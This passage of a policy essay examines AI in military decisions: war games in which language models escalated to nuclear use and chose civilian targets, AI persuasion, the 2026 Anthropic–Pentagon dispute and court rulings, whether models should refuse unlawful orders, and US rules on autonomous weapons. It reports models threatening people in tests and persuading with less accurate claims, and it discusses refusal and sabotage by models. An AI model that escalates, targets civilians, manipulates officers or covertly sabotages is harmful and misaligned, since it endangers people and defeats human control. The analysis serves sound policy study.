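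The best-known recent study is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 nuclear crises. On each turn a model signalled its intentions and then chose an action, which could differ from the signal. At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. Full strategic attacks were rare. No model chose to concede or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance.

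In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was restrained and tended to lose, but in games with a known deadline it escalated sharply towards the end. Software doesn't panic, so the most likely explanation is strategic, since waiting is riskier when the last turn decides the game. An American president under launch on warning has much the same reason to act before time runs out, even without panicking.

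The paper attracted little attention until King's College issued a press release on 24 February. According to skyresearch's critical account of the coverage, *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, many outlets had run the 95% figure within three days. The models were playing leaders who wanted to win, not advisers, but New Scientist's headline described them as "recommending" nuclear strikes. The study also used a small number of games and had no human players for comparison.

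*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined the more routine question of how models choose targets, using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 in 90 simulated crises across three regions. All three models chose civilian objects as targets, which the law of war forbids, at breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90, so an army's choice of supplier could change the number of such strikes almost fourfold. The average civilian harm that the models accepted also rose during a crisis, from 16.5 to 27.7 on the paper's scale of simulated casualties.

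Drinkall tested models as their makers released them, without adapting them for military use, and he says the results don't predict how an adapted system would behave. AI companies have also released much stronger models since both studies. Newer models may be more careful or just better at winning, and these results can't show which.

### From a move in a game to advice in a crisis

A model that fires a nuclear weapon in a game shows that its training doesn't prevent this when its instructions cast it as a leader in a contest. Armed forces therefore can't count on a model's built-in reluctance as a safeguard. Results also differ between models, and between games with and without a deadline, so tests of one model in one scenario reveal little about other models or scenarios.

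A model's move in a simulated crisis is much weaker evidence of the advice it would give a president. A model asked to play an aggressive leader may do so convincingly, as it would write a villain for a novel, and still urge caution when someone asks what to do. It may also recognise that it is in a game. The researcher sets its options, and people too choose differently when their options change. In the Nuclear Biscuit, two-thirds of participants launched, so a high rate of nuclear use isn't peculiar to machines, though the scenarios are too different for a direct comparison with Payne's 95%.

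AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* objects that these studies give AI a role it doesn't have in real nuclear decisions. This is a good answer to fears that a model will launch missiles by itself, but a weaker answer to worries about AI advice. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House official for arms control, imagines AI telling a president during a nuclear war which targets no longer matter and which have already been destroyed by other weapons. Such advice could reduce the number of strikes, but it could also be wrong in ways that nobody would have time to discover. None of the war games above tested this kind of advice.

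Even mildly biased advice could change how often officers strike. Suppose that officers working alone would strike in 20% of doubtful cases, and that a model recommends a strike in half of them, independently of what the officers think. Suppose also that officers change their minds in two-thirds of disagreements, as Holbrook's online participants did. The model then adds strikes in 0.8 × 0.5 × 2/3, or 26.7%, of cases and prevents them in 0.2 × 0.5 × 2/3, or 6.7%. The strike rate doubles to 40%, although a human approved every strike. The real effect would probably be smaller, since Holbrook's participants were less easily swayed towards killing than away from it. A model that recommended strikes less often than officers chose them would lower the rate.

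A better test would give serving officers a realistic crisis and randomly assign them good advice, bad advice or none. Researchers could then measure how often the advice was wrong and how often the officers noticed. Borger had trouble following two voices and a siren, and Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, point to the risk that AI will overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. The same test could examine that risk.

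### When the adviser argues

People deferred to Holbrook's robot even though it did little more than state its opinion. A modern language model can also give reasons, answer objections and adapt its argument to the listener. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

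The study is stronger evidence than a survey because participants donated money. But giving to a charity is a small and fairly private act, while an officer who approves a strike has training, rules and colleagues, and may have to defend the decision in court. The study can't show that a model could persuade a trained officer to approve an unlawful attack, but its results make it unsafe to assume that people will resist a model's arguments just because they have the final say.

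An earlier experiment led by Kobi Hackenburg, published in 2025 with almost 77,000 British participants, helps to explain how the persuasion works. The most persuasive models packed their answers with factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A targeting analyst with 200 names to review, or a president with six minutes to decide, mostly doesn't have time to check such claims.

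In tests since 2025, AI models have also threatened people. Persuasion is the more likely danger in a command centre, because an officer who is threatened knows something is wrong and can report it, while one whom the software has persuaded will probably describe the decision as his own. Armed forces could also benefit from AI's ability to persuade by having a second model argue against every proposed strike. This would help most if the second model had different data and a different maker, since two copies of the same system are likely to share the same mistakes.

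## Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026: pressure on the company that sets the safeguards

A language model supplied to the armed forces comes with limits that its maker chose. The contract forbids some uses, and training makes the model decline some requests. In early 2026 the US government tried to remove two such limits by threatening Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, rather than the people who use Claude.

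US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, lists intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation among Claude's uses. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) The fullest public account of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which relies on the two sides' emails and sworn statements. According to the order, the Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

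Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), weapons development. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The federal appeals court ruling on the dispute, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), describes what such warfare could involve: Claude identifies a target, determines that the conditions for an attack are met, and launches the strike.

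### From a contract clause to a deadline

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth, the defense secretary, made the demand general policy. In a memorandum quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, he told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Every contract for AI services had to include "any lawful use" wording within 180 days, by 8 July. Defense One (2026) explains that a use of AI would then have to meet only the legal standard for force in general, not a higher standard specific to AI.

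Amodei gave different reasons for the two refusals. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Better models might remove that objection. He objected to surveillance because the law had not caught up with what AI can do, a problem that more capable models would make worse. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), he argued that AI can combine location records, browsing history and social contacts, each fairly harmless alone, into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

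On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called his concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems, and cut it off from the department's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused and replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential.

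At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March, Hegseth made the designation formal under two laws. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had written the memo justifying it, which called Anthropic "hostile". On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

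That email makes the designation look more like a bargaining tool than a response to fear of sabotage. A dissatisfied customer can usually buy elsewhere, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon do so. The threats endangered far more than the $200 million agreement. In court, Anthropic presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

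The Pentagon had other suppliers. Scientific American reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to loosen their safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a memo to staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". Anthropic apologised for the memo after it leaked. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

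### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's wider ban. On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports that the court weighed financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of the military's AI supply during a war. The two courts also reached opposite results in their final rulings.

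| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create a "supply chain risk" under the statute | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does a bad motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Was the designation retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found that the company had no way to do this. Once the Pentagon has a model, Anthropic can't change it, shut it down or see what anyone asks it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press, and Lin held that punishing Anthropic for that criticism violated the First Amendment.

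Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, relied instead on the fact that Anthropic trains Claude before deployment to decline certain tasks. The 2018 statute covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" how a product works, and Katsas read "manipulate" as "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. This reading makes the company's motives irrelevant, and Katsas had no reason to doubt that they were noble. He also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

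The courts' factual findings are easier to reconcile than their results, because a company can train a model to refuse tasks even if it has no way to switch the model off. It is less clear how often Claude refused in practice. The D.C. Circuit says Claude's restrictions stopped government tasks more than once, and PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) lists tasks involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. Lin examined an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix it. None of these refusals involved a weapon. The D.C. Circuit majority thought it was enough that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC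 Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

This reading of the law is broad enough to cover a model trained to refuse help with biological weapons, since its operation has also been "manipulated". The main limit on the power is therefore the secretary's own finding that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work. Judge Karen Henderson objected in dissent that a contractor in Anthropic's position must now accept the secretary's demands or risk the label. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

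On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant the request because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

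The same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, which is hard to reconcile with RedState's account of the terms.

### Ninety seconds and a phone call

Michael's best-known argument against the limits uses a hypothetical missile attack on the United States that Claude could help to stop. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post report of the exchange about this scenario, and Futurism gives the reply that a defence official attributed to Amodei. Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* includes both sides' versions, and Michael gave his own to Pirate Wires. In March, after Anthropic had sued, he also gave a sworn account of a meeting.

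| Who gave the account | When | The threat | Anthropic's reported answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence official | January | Intercontinental ballistic missile | "You could call us and we'd work it out" |
| People familiar with the administration | Early December | Hypersonic missiles | Check with Anthropic during the attack |
| Michael, in an interview | No date given | Hypersonic barrage, 90 seconds to act | Perhaps an exception, but call each time |
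| Michael, under oath | 4 December | None named in the passage the court quotes | Call in real time to get an exception |
| People familiar with Anthropic's view | Early December | Hypersonic missiles | An offer on missile defence |

Anthropic called the phone-call story "patently false". Michael replied that 20 people in the room could confirm it.

The government's accounts agree about the call but differ on the month, the missile and how firm the demand was. "We'd work it out" could be a casual reassurance about a case nobody had considered, while requiring officers to ask permission every time would give Anthropic a veto. Michael's sworn statement supports the second reading. But Lin found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policies, and the company says it never wanted a role in operational decisions. Judging by the public evidence,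 calling was probably discussed, but it is unclear whether Anthropic ever proposed it as a contract term.

Even if Michael is entirely right, the contract could not have stopped an interceptor launch. An officer with 90 seconds to act could use Claude anyway, since Anthropic would not see it happen and lawyers would dispute the breach only afterwards. US forces kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. A vendor's limit is more likely to matter years earlier, when engineers leave the model out of a defence system because the terms forbid that use.

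A refusal by Claude is a more serious worry. Nobody could argue with a model in 90 seconds, and a backup running the same model would probably refuse too, which is a common-cause failure. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model before approving it for operations, and the model does not change after deployment. Those tests should catch a model that always refuses to track missiles, but they could easily miss one that refuses once in 10,000 attempts, or only when a real attack looks unlike the exercises.

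This job is also unlikely to go to a language model. Patriot could already fire at missiles automatically in 2003, using fixed rules. A ban on lethal autonomous warfare also does not have to cover a machine that destroys missiles, because missiles carry no people.

A written exception for missile defence would have made the call unnecessary. Michael's best reply is that nobody can list every emergency in advance, and by his own account he spent much of the talks inventing scenarios one at a time. He is right that an army can't negotiate exceptions during an attack, which is a good reason to write limits as clear categories with broad defensive exceptions, or to buy a different model. But it doesn't support the demand to drop the limit on mass surveillance, because a missile attack wouldn't make that change urgent.

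The Republic reports that Michael traced the dispute to a debate over Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, but also wanted a partner for work on swarms of armed drones and underwater vehicles. Some of those would attack people, so his account used missile defence, the easiest case for autonomy, to represent harder cases.

### Who should hold the veto?

Elected officials answer to voters, Congress and the courts for how they use force, while Amodei answers to a board and, since November, to public shareholders. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects to the uncertainty when a supplier of critical software keeps control over lawful uses. Another company might decide that its model must not help defend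 a particular ally, and voters could not remove the people who made that choice.

Anthropic agrees that the military makes military decisions, and says its own limits concern broad areas of use. But a ban on an area rules out every operation within it, so setting these limits is less separate from making military decisions than the company suggests.

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, describe how a supplier can constrain an army without giving it orders. It can train refusals into a model, change the model in an update or threaten to withdraw it. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, reports that by March Pentagon leaders had realised how indispensable Anthropic was and what losing access would mean. Wei and Shu propose state-owned software that sets the rules, keeps the records and requires human approval, with commercial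 models as replaceable parts inside it. Their paper reports no experiments, but if models were replaceable, a company could refuse without endangering an operation, and the government could leave a supplier without threatening anyone.

Their design also forbids a model's output from triggering an attack directly, which is close to Anthropic's own limit. But under their design, the state would own the rule and could delete it.

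The main weakness of "any lawful use" is that the government that wants to act also decides, at least at first, whether the act is lawful. Its lawyers may decide this in secret, and a court may rule years later or never. The wording therefore protects people from uses that the Pentagon already considers illegal, but not when its lawyers are wrong or when the law has a gap, as Amodei believes it has on surveillance.

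A company's limits on the use of its AI add protection only if the company can keep them under pressure. If Anthropic had given way on 27 February, its terms would have restrained only governments that had little objection to them. Anthropic held out, but it was very valuable and had many other customers. A small firm that depended on military contracts would probably have given way.

Anthropic's refusal kept the limit in place for Claude, but it did not put a person in charge of any weapon. The Pentagon could turn to companies with looser terms, and the January memorandum was meant to make those terms universal. The refusal made the dispute public but otherwise did little to safeguard autonomous weapons in general.

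The principle that elected officials should command the military justifies the Pentagon's refusing to buy Claude. Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes. But the principle doesn't justify threatening a company's unrelated business to make it change its terms, because voters gain no control over the military when officials remove a limit that way.

### Should the model itself refuse?

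In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a document describing the values it trains the model to hold. Its "many hands" argument is that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens, and that they fail if enough of those others refuse. AI could remove this check by doing these people's work. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of the hands and to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold the person to account, and whether the action is open or depends on concealment.

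Suppose a coup needs 100 people, and each has a 95% chance of going along. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 cooperate is only 0.6%. If one equally compliant AI model does all their work, the plotters succeed 95% of the time. Running 100 copies of the model adds little protection, because the copies share the same training and will mostly make the same choice. Real soldiers don't decide independently either, so 0.6% is too low, but they are still a much stronger check than one compliant model.

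Training the model to refuse would restore some of the protection. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, argues that AI agents should refuse to break important laws even when ordered to by the people they work for, especially in government. This partly answers the complaint about private vetoes, because legislatures, not companies, write the law. It would also give a model something like a soldier's duty to refuse clearly illegal orders.

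Someone still has to interpret the law. A model that always accepts the Pentagon's interpretation will refuse only what the Pentagon's lawyers would have stopped anyway. If it relies on its own interpretation, the company that trained it is deciding legal questions for the armed forces. Limiting refusals to flagrant cases, such as firing on peaceful protesters or arresting legislators to stop a vote, reduces this problem and leaves people to decide on most strikes whose legality is doubtful.

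The practical objection is that a weapon that may refuse orders is unreliable and may refuse wrongly. Like a launch crew, a model has only the information it is given. An officer could describe protesters as enemy fighters, or divide an illegal task into steps that each look harmless. The model could also mistake a lawful order for an unlawful one. Suppose one request in 10,000 is clearly unlawful, and a model refuses 95% of unlawful requests and 1% of lawful ones. It would refuse about 101 of the 10,000 requests, and about 100 of those would be lawful.

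Whether this is tolerable depends mostly on the deadline. If each refusal sends a proposed target to a lawyer, 101 extra reviews are a small burden for catching one crime. In a 90-second missile defence, a 1% refusal rate would let one attack in a hundred through for no good reason. The argument for refusal is weakest there, and strongest for domestic surveillance or a purge of officials, where hours of delay rarely endanger anyone. During an actual attempt to seize power, the model's refusals would also be right more often, because far more of the requests would be unlawful.

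In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that responsibility for lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". That is a sound rule for assigning blame after an attack. A model that declines to take part doesn't break the rule, because the humans can still act by other means.

Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to object openly but not to deceive people or sabotage their work. An officer who gets an open refusal knows at once that he needs another tool, and the refusal may leave a record. If a model pretended to help but deliberately aimed badly, that would be the kind of sabotage that both supply-chain statutes describe.

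It is unclear how much of this applies to military models, because Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and acknowledges that some specialised ones don't fully fit it. The government could also buy a model without such training, or force a company to retrain one. A government may need to pressure only one company to overcome the refusals of every copy of a model, whereas if 100 soldiers refused, it would have to persuade, threaten or replace many of them.

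## Laws and agreements that reserve the decision to humans

Anthropic's limits applied only to Claude, and only while the company refused to drop them. Rules for every American weapon have to come from the government. The main one is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It binds the armed services, the regional and specialised commands, and the defence agencies. Its central requirement is that the people who command or operate weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

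The directive doesn't define "appropriate", but it attaches some engineering requirements to the phrase. Testers must try each system in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. Its controls must show which actions belong to the operator and which to the machine, report the system's status, and let the operator switch functions on and off. The officer who readied Patriot launchers in 2003, apparently unaware that the batteries were in automatic mode, needed such a display.

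Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must also approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three officials must approve it again before troops receive it. A substantial change to its algorithms, missions, operating environment or targets can trigger a new review.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review. The most important exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire at objects, not people. Patriot and Aegis seem to fit this description. The exemption is understandable, because a crew under missile attack can't do without such a system, but it means that the weapons whose operators have the least time to think don't get the senior review.

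The directive is internal policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite all of it without asking Congress. It sets no penalties of its own, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomy in weapons in early June 2026, in a national security memorandum known as NSPM-11. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of the Bloomberg report on targeting doctrine. That put the deadline in early September. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. The policy may still have changed, since the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it.

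In a passage quoted by NDTV, the doctrine says that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't provide them.

The current directive already permits such systems if they pass review, so a rewrite wouldn't have to legalise them. It could weaken the review, widen the exemptions or change the definitions. In July, Just Security published an argument that the definitions should be updated but not overhauled, because nobody agrees on what an autonomous weapon is. The directive concerns weapons that can select *and* engage targets by themselves. A bill from Senator Adam Schiff, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, covers many more weapons because it includes any that can identify, select *or* engage targets by themselves.

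### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Congress could put the main rules out of the Pentagon's reach by writing them into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed this in June, in its draft of the annual defence authorisation act. As the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes it, the text would turn the directive's review process into law and add more specific requirements:

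- Human operators must be able to supervise a system and to intervene or end an attack.
- Fail-safe mechanisms must allow manual control.
- The people in control must receive adequate monitoring data.
- The system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
- The Pentagon must keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- Nobody may use AI or autonomy for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

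The shared repository of near misses could do a lot of good at low cost. Patriot's developers apparently learned nothing from the Vincennes, and the repository would make such lessons harder to overlook. But it would depend on operators admitting to errors, which they are unlikely to do if an entry can hurt their careers.

Other parts of the bill are weaker than they look. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the bill essentially bans lethal force by AI "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", so the ban's strictness depends on how "appropriate" is interpreted. The committee also told the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and it assigned the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

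Most of the wording comes from a Democratic bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons, with large parts of another by Mark Kelly, the senator whom Hegseth censured over the "illegal orders" video. Republicans on the committee accepted it. The Pentagon's ethical principles call for the ability to shut down a system that shows "unintended behavior", and the bill text published by the Office of Senator Coons (2026) extends this to "unintended or illegal behavior". An operator could then cite the law when shutting down a system that was acting illegally but working as its designers intended. However, the text does not protect an operator who uses this ability to stop an illegal attack that a commander wanted.

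Schiff's bill goes further. It would make one commander accountable for each attack or class of attacks, however much the AI contributed. Systems would have to record operators' actions as well as the machine's reasoning, and show operators "the quality and sufficiency" of the data in use. That last requirement addresses what went wrong at Minab, where some staff assumed that Maven would flag stale intelligence. But the bill applies to weapon systems. Although it counts functions such as cueing and ranking targets as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, a lawyer could still argue that Maven is separate software that the bill doesn't cover.

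None of this was law on 5 December. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), though MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* gives 219 to 206. The House version has its own programme for reporting AI incidents. The Senate never debated the committee's draft because Democrats blocked it eight days before the House vote, partly in objection to the war in Iran.

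Negotiators then worked on a compromise. Richman (2026) reports in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill* that on 3 December the Senate's majority leader took the first procedural step towards a package that would fund the government and might include the defence bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, expected the final text within days and noted that some version had passed every year for half a century. Negotiators could still drop or narrow the AI rules. If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and a new Congress starts again. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, and Reed, who co-wrote the wording, is in line to lead the Senate committee.

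Even if the rules pass, enforcement will mostly fall to Congress, because courts are reluctant to second-guess how the armed forces fight. Congress can hold hearings, demand records and withhold money. The practical gain would be that a defence secretary could no longer repeal the rules without Congress.

### What the nuclear promises cover

The clearest promises are about nuclear weapons, perhaps because few people openly want a computer to launch them. But the promises differ in which part of the process they reserve for humans.

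| Text | What must stay human | Force |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French pledge, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Political promise |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political promise |
| US defence act for fiscal 2025 | Positive human action in the president's decisions on nuclear use | Policy written into law |
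| UN General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI | Recommendation |
| Senate committee draft for fiscal 2027 | The decision to launch or detonate | Binding if enacted |

The oldest of these texts is also the broadest, because it includes the word "informing". On a strict reading, it requires a person to check an AI's assessment before it reaches the president, much as NORAD's staff confirm a warning by voice with the sensor sites. None of the later texts clearly requires this.

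Presidents Biden and Xi made their statement at a meeting in Peru. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) says they agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a launch. The White House's account at the time mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The difference matters for launch crews, who carry out a decision that someone else has made. The statement created no inspections or penalties, and it does not legally bind either government's successors. It was still worth having because China had not joined the Western pledge.

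The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 was the country's first law on AI in nuclear weapons, according to *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by the campaign group Encode. It allows AI in early warning and strategic communications but keeps the final authorisation with humans. A summary in ETO AGORA, a database of AI policy, adds that under the act AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards or alter how the forces validate messages from command. The ban in the Senate's 2027 draft doesn't mention message validation, though a corrupted validation system could give a crew a false order that looks genuine. The 2025 provision is a statement of policy and attaches no consequence to a breach.

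Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wants to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well as launch. The committee left out the targeting ban, so under its text an AI could choose every target in a nuclear strike as long as a human decided to launch it. Gillibrand's ban would probably rule out the AI adviser that Pranay Vaddi imagined, which would tell a president during a war which targets no longer matter. Ruling it out might prevent a disastrous error, or it might mean that the United States strikes a city for no military reason because staff couldn't update the plan in time. A narrower rule that let AI propose removing targets but never adding them would keep most of the benefit.

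The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (Office of Senator Slotkin, 2026) argues that the decision to launch should remain "solely with the Commander in Chief, not machines". Such a ban keeps the decision from machines but does not address what say other people should have in it. A rule requiring only that a human make the final decision would also permit Perimeter, with duty officers in its bunker, and an American launch on a false alarm.

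In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command. It calls on nuclear-armed states to keep human control over these systems and to publish policies that say so. More than 110 countries voted for it, more than 40 abstained, and a few, including the United States and Russia, voted against. Human control was already US policy, so the American vote can't have been a rejection of the principle itself. The resolution is a recommendation and doesn't bind any state, however it voted.

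No treaty governs autonomy in other weapons. In November 2026 the 128 members of the UN convention on certain conventional weapons agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, a newsletter summary of press reports, says some countries rejected the word "negotiate". Nearly 100 countries had wanted binding rules quickly, while the United States had proposed five more years of work on a non-binding text. Any member can block the result, because all of them have to agree. In the meantime, the ordinary law of war, including the duty to take feasible precautions, applies whether a person or a program picks the target.

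### The rules against the five pressures

All these texts assume that the danger comes from the machine and that a human with authority will decide freely. The table compares the texts with the pressures people faced in the earlier cases. For the Senate draft, it uses the provisions that the Arms Control Association describes, and for Schiff's bill, it uses the section on design and safety.

| Pressure | Directive 3000.09 | Senate committee draft | Schiff's bill | Nuclear promises |
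|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of harm | Nothing | Nothing | Records may help investigators later | Nothing |
| Rank and punishment | Nothing | Nothing | Commander has the final say | Nothing |
| Deadline | No minimum time | No minimum time | No minimum time | No minimum time |
| Quota | Nothing | Target records could expose one | Records of operators' actions could expose one | Nothing |
| Machine's advice | Testing, training, clear controls | Monitoring data and target records | Warnings about poor data, duty to analyse output | AI may advise but not decide |

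The rules are strongest against bad machine advice. They offer little against the other four pressures, mostly evidence for a later inquiry. For example, the directive's anti-tamper measures protect a weapon from unauthorized users, but they would not stop an operator with valid codes whose child has been kidnapped to force him to use it.

Some provisions may make refusal harder. "Human responsibility" in these texts means the responsibility of the person in charge. Schiff's bill, for example, gives the designated commander "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control". This is a good way to stop commanders from blaming software, but the commander is also the person most likely to overrule an analyst.

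The sections of the committee's bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), that come closest to offering protection are unrelated to AI. One modifies protections for whistleblowers. Another concerns notice to Congress when certain generals and admirals lose their posts or leave early, which could make it more awkward to dismiss an officer for objecting. A third is headed "Inapplicability to retired members of punitive articles affecting political speech", which suggests a response to Kelly's case. Whistleblower law generally protects people who report wrongdoing, but a report usually comes too late to stop a strike. An analyst who refuses to approve a target still relies on the old duty to disobey clearly illegal orders, and bears the risk of being wrong about whether the order is illegal.

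### What would help the person who refuses

Five additions would address the gaps more directly. None of them is new as an idea, and each has a cost.

Commanders could set a minimum review time, such as ten minutes for each person or building on a list. This would have ruled out the 20-second approvals in Gaza. Reviewers could still wait ten minutes and then approve the target without checking it, so commanders would also need to measure attention. Airports do this by inserting pictures of fake weapons into baggage scans. A targeting cell could plant entries it knows are wrong, but it would need strict controls to ensure they were removed before any strike. A reviewer who catches half of all errors would miss five planted entries in a row about 3% of the time, and ten in a row about 0.1% of the time.

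A second reviewer should work outside the chain of command, with a separate career path and, just as importantly, separate evidence. A second analyst who reads the same old database entry will approve the same school as a target. Hegseth's cuts to the civilian-harm teams also show that the post needs legal protection, or the people it inconveniences will abolish it.

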